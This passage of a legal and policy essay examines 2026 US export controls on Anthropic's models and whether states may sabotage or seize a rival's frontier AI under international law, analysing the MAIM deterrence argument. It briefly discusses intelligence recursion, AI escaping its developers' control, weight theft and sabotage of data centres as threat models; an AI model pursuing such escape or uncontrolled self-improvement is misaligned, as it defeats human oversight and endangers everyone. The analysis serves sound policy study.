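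A harder problem for Commerce is that users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to its release. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rule still does not cover finished programs. The essay therefore argues that Commerce's reading stretches the rule considerably.

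Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government's position. He finds the general legal framework plausible and suggests that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That theory would cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones such as recipes. A complete ban on foreign users would still require showing that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, which the parties disputed. The letter also applied to the models themselves, not to particular kinds of answers.

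The Next Web (2026) reported that an American customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed.

Even if the company had won, its victory would not have refuted the home-state view. A judgment that Commerce had exceeded its powers would mean that the wrong official had acted or had used the wrong statute, not that the United States had wronged Kenya or Norway. International law lets each state decide which of its own institutions may control exports, and Congress could give BIS the missing power.

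### Restoration and the European reaction

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to their foreign employees, no longer required a licence. Anthropic's own foreign staff were also exempt. Anthropic described the approved customers as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place.

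On 30 June Lutnick sent another letter ending the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Less is known about what the company gave in return. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what this involved. Fried cites reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before their release. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the scope of the controls if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

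Europeans paid more attention to how easily Washington had turned the service off than to the jailbreak. France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", a risk that people had raised repeatedly in the preceding months. A *kill switch* here means a foreign government's power to cut off a technology that others depend on. Fried recommends that European governments treat frontier models as critical infrastructure and plan for losing access to them at short notice.

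### The American review system up to December 2026

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to rule out such a directive. The order set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose.

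Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or prior approval for new models, which contradicts Fried's description of the order as requiring companies to hand over models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. As Just Security explained, Trump could not simply have made the system compulsory, because licensing needs a statutory basis and the order relied on none.

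Later events gave reason to doubt the word "voluntary". On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

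The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of Trump, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and drew the obvious conclusion. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British agency might have to wait for Washington's permission before testing a model that would soon be running in British hospitals.

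Conner is right that the government had shown it could punish a refusal. It is less clear how much this influenced OpenAI's decision, since the company also wanted good relations with the government and described the limited release as a short-term step. A developer can legally decline the arrangement, but would have to consider what happened in June.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which added more voluntary promises, covering internal controls and audits of frontier models. Trump signed another executive order the same day, but it mainly tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no duties on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year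 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and early access under Executive Order 14409 | Order in June, framework in August | No, although the framework is secret |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | Yes, while it lasted |
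| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | No, OpenAI agreed to a request |
| White House accord on controls and audits | 29 September | No |
| Interim rule on renting restricted chips abroad | 16 November | Yes |

Congress had not settled the matter by the start of December. Members were negotiating over a defence bill that might include a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving China remote access to them. In June, while the Remote Access Security Act was pending, Commerce acted as though it already had the power the bill would confer.

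### Foreign users have no say

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model it withdrew. Most people in the world cannot vote in American elections, and nobody consulted them or their governments. Self-government, given earlier as a reason for letting the territorial state decide, is also a reason against letting the home state decide alone, because a Kenyan tax official is then subject to decisions by politicians who are not accountable to her.

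Defenders reply that no country gives foreigners a vote on its exports. A Kenyan can complain to Kenya's government, which chose the supplier and can choose another. Criddle's objection to imposing law on foreigners without their endorsement also applies only weakly here, because the directive ordered Anthropic, not Kenyans, to act. It would apply more strongly if Washington required Kenyan officials to follow American rules about what to ask a model as a condition of using it.

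This reply is persuasive about a single product with good substitutes, but weaker when a few companies in one country make the best models and also run many of the data centres. Kenya can then choose between suppliers, but all of them may be subject to the same government. The home state may still have the right to decide, but it has more reason to consult the people its decision will affect.

The objection is different for foreigners who live in the United States. They pay American taxes and obey American law, yet they lost access because of their nationality. Rozenshtein noted that controls on the weights might even have kept some Anthropic researchers from working on the flaw that worried the government.

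### No country can appeal its classification

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the clearest example of a home state sorting other countries into groups. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips without a licence and presumptively denied them to twenty-three countries under arms embargoes. Every other country could import roughly 50,000 high-end chips between 2025 and 2027 before it needed licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

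Völkerrechtsblog objects that a country in the middle group could not demand an explanation or appeal to any international body. The public could comment on the rule, but foreign governments had no real chance to challenge its premises. The essay proposes public criteria and a right of review, but acknowledges that these would still produce a ranking of countries and that powerful states would have the most influence over the criteria. The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that international oversight of a dangerous technology is possible, but it inspects countries without nuclear weapons far more closely than those that have them.

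American officials could answer that they are accountable at home. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce on 18 June for its legal reasoning, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an American company, could go to court. Such checks can help foreign users indirectly, since a ruling for the company might have restored access for everyone. But neither Congress nor an American court has to consider what a Kenyan ministry has lost.

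Proposed reforms mostly don't address this gap. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and the Center for American Progress wants public disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override, but none of these measures would give a foreign government a hearing. A home state could offer one and still keep the final say, for example by giving its reasons to affected governments in confidence and reviewing the decision after a month. Refusing even that much to a close ally would be difficult to defend.

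### When a model disappears overnight

The outage lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. There is little sign that it shut down essential public services, but this was an easy test because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A ministry that had used one model for three years to process tax returns might have no substitute ready if it lost access.

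Some customers may not know that they depend on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's software might switch to the newest model automatically, and advised clients to find every place where their systems called Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A hospital, for example, might discover its dependence only when its appointment system stopped working.

The best reply is that some dangers are too urgent for a notice period. If anyone with a laptop could use a model to break into power stations, giving customers 30 days' notice would also tell attackers that they had 30 days left to use it. A home state that waited would put the hospital's convenience ahead of other people's safety, possibly including that of the hospital's own patients.

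That reply justifies an immediate shutdown only while the danger lasts and nothing milder will contain it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them. The letter of 26 June suggests that a milder measure was possible, since Commerce let selected organisations back in. But Commerce took two weeks to do so, and the infrastructure operators that Anthropic named were American. A Norwegian power company with the same need for the model had to wait until July.

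### Whether withdrawal could be unlawful coercion

Intervention is unlawful only if it coerces another state over a matter that is that state's own to decide. The June directive was not coercive, however much it inconvenienced foreign governments, because the United States was not demanding that any of them change a policy.

Suppose the United States tells Kenya to change its vote at the United Nations or lose access to the model that processes its tax returns. The vote is plainly Kenya's to decide, so the argument would be about whether the threat is coercion. The United States would rely on the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice did not treat US economic pressure on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. If a state may stop buying another country's sugar to pressure its government, it is not obvious why the state may not also stop selling that country software.

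Kenya would reply that Nicaragua could at least try to sell its sugar elsewhere, whereas Kenya could not replace its tax system before the vote. The court dealt with the economic measures in little more than a sentence, so a later court could treat Kenya's case as different. But Kenya's argument also applies to fuel, spare parts and banking services. If cutting these off were unlawful whenever the customer had become dependent, a supplier state might never be free to stop providing them.

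The most sensible way to distinguish export control from coercion is by the state's purpose. A state that withdraws a model because it is dangerous is controlling its own exports, even if the consequences abroad are severe. Withdrawing a safe model to dictate another country's vote, when that country cannot replace the model, comes much closer to coercion. Even then, the United States would have the stronger argument under current law.

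The AI Diffusion Rule raised a milder version of the problem for its middle group of countries. A government in that group could double its chip allowance by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards. The offer pressured governments on a matter that each country may decide for itself. But a government that refused lost nothing it already had a right to, so a court would probably regard the offer as hard bargaining.

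Kenya's position would be stronger if the United States had promised to keep the service going, as the 1956 friendship treaty helped Nicaragua. Kenya should therefore seek a commitment from Washington as well as from the developer. The two governments could agree on a notice period and an exemption for essential services, except in real emergencies. If Washington refused, Kenya would at least know before moving its tax system onto an American model.

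## The view that a threatened state may act without consent

Norway can refuse to host an AI system run by an American company, and the United States can order the company to switch it off. China can do neither, but on the self-protection view it may still disable the system in Norway if the system gravely threatens China.

Suppose the American company begins its largest training run yet on the Norwegian servers and describes the model as a product for businesses. Some analysts in Beijing believe the model will be able to do AI research by itself and give the United States a military lead that China could never close. Others expect a somewhat better office assistant. Even the company's engineers will not know who is right until they test the model.

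A defender of the view would point out that China has nobody to ask for consent, because the governments that could stop the run may be the ones that gain from it, and the United States could veto any request to the Security Council. If the more pessimistic analysts are right, China could lose the ability to protect itself while it waited for permission.

### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

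The most discussed version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that races towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument for critics. It has five main premises:

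1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others. It could develop new weapons faster than they could respond, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents.
2. Other states could not rely on its promises. An American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.
3. A small lead could grow very quickly through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. The leading state might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies too.
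4. Rival governments would recognise the danger, since their intelligence agencies already have reason to watch foreign AI projects.
5. They could act on it. Frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or defend, on a fragile supply of chips, and on companies with weak security.

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that states will disrupt a rival's bid for dominance, and that expecting this may deter a state from making one. They describe espionage, cyber disruption and physical attack as responses, with wider hostilities as a last resort. A reader who defended the thesis online suggested adding the theft of a rival's model weights, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

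### Prediction, recommendation and permission

When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the "default regime", they are making a prediction, but they also recommend it. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates these claims for the case of an American lead. Delaney thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The prediction as a whole then has a probability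 of about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a prediction can be unlikely even when each step in it is fairly plausible.

According to Delaney, whether states should want such a standoff depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they have more time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

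Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a threatened state can have a right to attack, which is a separate claim from saying that it is likely or wise to do so. Political scientists at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it can be a proportionate way to preserve the balance of power.

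This is a serious moral argument. If a neighbour were about to gain permanent control over your life, the fact that he had not yet used it would be little comfort. But under international law, not every bid for power is an act of war, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not work through the legal tests for self-defence. They also do not show that China would judge the danger better than the Norwegians who would live near the explosion.

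### Self-defence requires an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. It held that supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. Training a model is much further from an armed attack, because the company in Norway is running calculations on its own machines and nobody in China has been harmed. The court's ruling on armaments also suggests that building a powerful model is not in itself unlawful.

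The closest analogy is to nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice did not treat possessing them as unlawful in itself. It said that whether a policy of deterrence was an illegal threat depended on how the state proposed to use the weapons. A state has a weaker case for self-defence against an unfinished model with no military user than against a finished warhead.

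China's lawyers might cite another part of that opinion. The court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. But that passage concerns which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, not whether fear for its survival creates that right.

The 1996 opinion also raises a difficulty for MAIM as a deterrence strategy. The court said that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to carry it out is an unlawful threat. China therefore could not avoid the legal problem by merely threatening to bomb the data centre.

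Sincere fear is not enough to justify force either. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court held that the test of necessity in self-defence is objective and leaves no room for a state's discretion. This test matters because experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be as powerful as China might fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon in an operation it could never fully rehearse, while the defender used decoys, moved its launchers and kept critical systems off the internet. On his account, the United States could gain a large economic and military advantage and still be unable to conquer China.

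Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, observes that leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war more than its actual capabilities do. He is right about the causes of war, but a war that a leader started because of a mistaken belief would still be unlawful.

Even if the United States had attacked China, that alone would not entitle China to bomb Norway. Some states claim a right to strike attackers in another country if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes as legally contested both that doctrine and the preventive self-defence that American officials asserted after September 2001. Norway would have an especially good reply to a claim that it was unwilling or unable to act if China had never asked it to inspect the data centre.

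### Imminence and the *Caroline*

Many lawyers accept some right to act against an imminent attack, because a state that waits to be attacked may be too late to defend itself. Others point out that Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes the right as covering both actual and imminent attacks.

The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River at night, seized the ship on the American side, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. In later correspondence, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".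 It also had to show that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the principle but argued that the raid had met it.

China could not meet Webster's test in the Norwegian case. A training run lasts for weeks or months, which leaves time to deliberate, and China could try diplomacy or ask for an inspection. The *Caroline* correspondence also predates the UN Charter of 1945, so lawyers disagree about how much of its rule still applies.

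A more permissive reading treats an attack as imminent when the defender has its last opportunity to act. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of cyber operations by a group of legal experts, adopts a version of this reading. Under it, a state may act first, even if the attack is not minutes away, when its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now.

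This reading suits MAIM better, because MAIM's defenders fear that action will come too late once a rival has superintelligence. China might plausibly say that its last good opportunity to act would end when training did. But it would also have to show that the United States was committed to an attack, not just that it would have the means. Before any attack, the company would have to finish the model and find that it has dangerous abilities, the US government would have to take it over for military use, and the president would have to decide to use it against China.

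Better evidence could change the answer. Suppose China intercepted a signed order to use the model against its nuclear command system as soon as training ended. China would then know that an attack was planned, when it was due and what part the data centre played. Its claim that the attack was imminent would be much stronger, but it would still have to consider whether something less destructive than a missile would stop the attack.

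Grimal and Pollard (2022) go beyond the last-opportunity reading in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They favour letting AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative. Mueller states the more usual view in a footnote. He writes that *pre-emptive* war, meant to strike just before an enemy does, may be legal, but that *preventive* war, fought now because the attacker expects fighting later to be worse, usually is not. Given what China knows, an attack on the Norwegian training run would be preventive.

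### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Israel said that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and use them against it. Israel also said it had to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over the city.

China could say much the same about a model that no one could safely attack after training. The Security Council did not accept Israel's argument. In Resolution 487, which all members supported, including the United States, it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the matter.

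The resolution does not prove that a state can never act before an attack, because the Council is a political body and its members could condemn this strike without agreeing on a general rule about imminence. But the facts were in some ways more favorable to Israel than those of the Norwegian case would be to China. Israel and Iraq had a history of war, and people already knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

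*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that states recognise superintelligence as a threat to everyone and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against its development. It cites a recent example, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Those strikes show that powerful states will attack a programme they fear, but lawyers disputed their legality. The draft also cites the Security Council's powers, which a single state cannot use on its own. If the treaty came into force, its members could agree to accept such measures against one another, but they could not waive the rights of a state that had refused to join.

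### Countermeasures

A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state uses to make another state stop or repair its breach of international law. For example, if the United States broke a trade treaty with China, China might suspend some of its own obligations to the United States until the breach ended.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out the conditions. The other state must already have broken an obligation to the state that responds. The response must be proportionate, aimed at the state responsible, and reversible as far as possible. The responding state should normally demand compliance first, then announce its measures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. If it is wrong about the original breach, it is responsible for its own unlawful act.

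On the facts so far, China cannot identify a breach. No general rule forbids a large training run, and the company's acts do not automatically count as acts of the United States. Countermeasures respond to a wrong that has already happened, so fear that the United States will break the law next year does not justify them. Norway may have done nothing wrong either, in which case China could not aim countermeasures at it.

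China would have a stronger case if it had a treaty with the United States requiring notice of very large training runs and the United States had hidden such a run. China could then suspend its own reporting, or some other obligation, until the United States complied. An American intrusion into a Chinese laboratory might also count as a prior wrong, but states disagree about when such an intrusion breaches sovereignty.

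Even a clear breach would not permit a missile strike, because the articles expressly exclude countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. This could also rule out cyber operations with physical effects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force. An intrusion that paused the Norwegian run for a day without damaging anything would be easier to justify as a countermeasure, but China would still have to be responding to a breach.

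### The plea of necessity

The *plea of necessity* excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, even if no one else has done wrong. The state's act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the peril.

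In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. When attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The commission cited this as an example of necessity, and it seems to support destroying someone else's property to prevent a disaster. But the ship was an abandoned wreck on the high seas. Bombing the data centre, a working building on Norwegian soil, would be a use of force against Norway. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of the ban on aggression, and the commission's scheme does not support using the plea to avoid the Charter's limits on force.

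If the American company lost control of its model, the plea would fit better than self-defence, because there might be no attack by any state, only an accident that threatened everyone. China could then argue that it had to break a lesser obligation to keep the model from spreading, for example by interfering with communications it had promised by treaty to protect.

A state acting without consent would still have to prove the danger. Hungary cited ecological necessity to justify abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The court did accept that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. That helps people who are sure superintelligence would be catastrophic, but China's own analysts disagree about what the model in Norway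 will do.

China would have particular trouble with the rule about contributing to the danger. If Chinese laboratories were racing to build the same kind of model, the United States could say that China had helped create the emergency it was relying on. A country that had stayed out of the race would have a better claim but might be less able to act on it.

### Visibility and red lines

Several critics doubt that MAIM is accurate even as a prediction. Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A government can usually see a nuclear missile coming, knows who fired it, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to retaliate. AI progress has no event as clear as a missile launch. The United States could build slightly larger data centres and train slightly better models each month, and China might never find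 a moment that justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without human researchers. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

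Vague threats can deter. But recursion is a matter of degree, as Delaney notes, because people may hand research over to AI gradually. A vague red line is also more useful as a warning than as a justification for acting. China could frighten the United States by saying it might act against "destabilising" research, but it could not prove an attack was imminent merely by showing that the research fit China's own description.

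Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply on attribution. A nuclear power must know whom to retaliate against, but sabotage can stop a project even if its victim never learns who was responsible. However, secrecy is hard to reconcile with the legal justifications, because a state acting in self-defence has to report to the Security Council and one taking countermeasures normally has to give notice. China could hardly claim to be exercising a legal right if it sabotaged the run and denied doing so.

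Rivals also have to interpret what they observe correctly. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that needed far fewer of them. The first mistake could lead to an unnecessary attack, and the second could let a rival gain the lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

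Better spying might reduce both errors, but it carries risks. Arnold points out that an agent who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that laboratories would have to secure their models well enough to keep them from terrorists and criminals, but loosely enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. It is hard to see how a company could reliably do both.

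### Escalation

An attack on a data centre might escalate into a wider conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore find the chance of American dominance less frightening than the chance of nuclear war. If Washington expected them to decide this, it might ignore their threats to attack.

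Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, the RAND critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja were answering, made a simpler objection. The United States would lose its programme whether it gave in and stopped or carried on and China destroyed it, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that China could begin with limited disruption and make each step more damaging. The United States would then have to spend money on protection, and might switch to less alarming research. This is plausible if each side interprets the other's moves correctly, but critics doubt that they would.

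Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND group's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the Cold War stopped short of nuclear war because neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference clearer. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the initial cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when the value of winning is

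V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worth making only if victory is worth more than 102. At a 10% chance, the figure rises to 910. As the chance of success approaches zero, no realistic prize is large enough, which is why submarines that can survive a first strike make war less likely. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is no longer safe, because the side that falls behind has no comparable second strike and also suffers if the leader builds a system that escapes control. However, the model assumes that the winner dominates completely, which Fearon denies.

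Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself causes most of these dangers. Without agreed escalation steps and ways to check each other's projects, frightened states might attack earlier and with less warning. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give governments a reason to accept inspections. Critics do sometimes blame MAIM for risks that would exist anyway. But telling both governments to prepare for sabotage could make those risks worse, and nobody has evidence from a real AI standoff to settle the matter.

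The two sides disagree most sharply about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate as showing belligerent intentions. Mazarr wants states to disperse and harden their AI systems so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. If the company in Norway moved its servers into a mountain to protect them from thieves, Beijing might see the move as preparation for conquest. Hardening alone is therefore poor evidence that an attack is coming.

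### Whether anyone would detect a decisive lead in time

How well MAIM works depends heavily on the speed of an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. Delaney adds that a slow recursion might be easy to notice but give rivals time to catch up, while a very fast one might create a decisive lead before anyone noticed. MAIM works best between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough for rivals to notice.

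On an optimistic view, outsiders would get plenty of warning. Large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity, and companies like to announce what their models can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. AI has to take over many parts of research before it can do all of it, so a rival might see the change in published work, hiring and the use of computing power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. He also reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden, decisive defeat.

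The worrying interpretation is that those signs show that AI is improving but not when it becomes dangerous. American officials from two administrations said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. The dispute over Fable 5 is more troubling, because even the US government and the model's developer could not agree on how dangerous the jailbreak was. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than either. It would struggle particularly to tell whether AI systems were helping researchers or had begun to replace them, because the same computers might be used for both.

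The 2026 cases suggest that a threatened state could detect visible AI products but might miss secret research. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview, but a government that wanted a decisive lead would have good reason to keep its system secret. The Fable dispute does not prove that detection is impossible, since it concerned one flaw in a cyber model rather than a system that could conduct research on its own.

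Neither reading does much to help China justify force. If it can watch a dangerous lead develop over many months, it probably has time to complain, seek inspections and try measures short of an attack. If the lead could appear in a few days, China would probably have to strike before it had good evidence. The hardest case arises when the evidence is clear, the United States refuses to discuss it, and there is still just enough time to act. China would then have a strong moral argument for disabling the system, but unless it could also show that an armed attack was imminent, it would have no settled legal right to use force in Norway.

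## The view that only an international body can authorise force or seizure

China would have a clear legal right to disable the system in Norway if the UN Security Council authorised it. On the international view, China needs permission from a body like this before it bombs the data centre or takes the weights, however good its own evidence seems.

### Why a state should not judge its own claim

A state that acts alone against a foreign AI system makes the accusation, judges it and enforces the judgment. China's analysts might misread the Norwegian project, and its leaders would have a motive to accept the mistake, since an attack would also set back an American competitor. Norwegians would suffer for the error. Other states could then claim the same right. The United States might bomb a Chinese laboratory based only on its own analysts' assessment, and China would probably retaliate.

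Defenders of this view often cite Iraq. The United States invaded in March 2003, chiefly on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while UN inspectors were asking for more time. The United States found no stockpiles. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that this failure would make it nearly impossible to win international agreement to another preventive war. The United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 without the Security Council's approval.

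An international body can also be wrong, and its members have their own interests. But the United States presented its case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and it and Britain later stopped seeking a resolution to authorise the war because they could not get it passed. Those who doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were right. One example cannot show that groups usually judge better than single states, though it does show why an accuser should have to persuade someone other than itself.

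### How the Security Council authorises action

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat need not involve an armed attack or even a broken law. The Council has applied the term to international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, in 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could therefore act against a dangerous training run long before China could lawfully do so in self-defence.

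Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can call for provisional measures, such as a pause in training while inspectors visit. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, such as requiring every state to stop selling chips to the company. If the Council thinks such measures are inadequate, it can turn to military force under Article 42. UN members must carry out its binding decisions, which override their duties under other treaties.

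The UN Security Council has no army, because states never made the agreements that were supposed to supply one. Instead, it authorises willing states to use force. In November 1990 it allowed countries helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" against Iraq unless Iraqi forces left by 15 January 1991.

The closest precedent for seizing a technology is UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted after the 1991 Gulf War. It required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq also had to give the International Atomic Energy Agency custody of material it could use in nuclear weapons. The Council could similarly order an American company to delete its AI model's weights or hand them to inspectors. Enforcement would be harder than in Iraq because weights, unlike missiles, can be copied, and inspectors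 could not easily prove that nobody had kept a copy.

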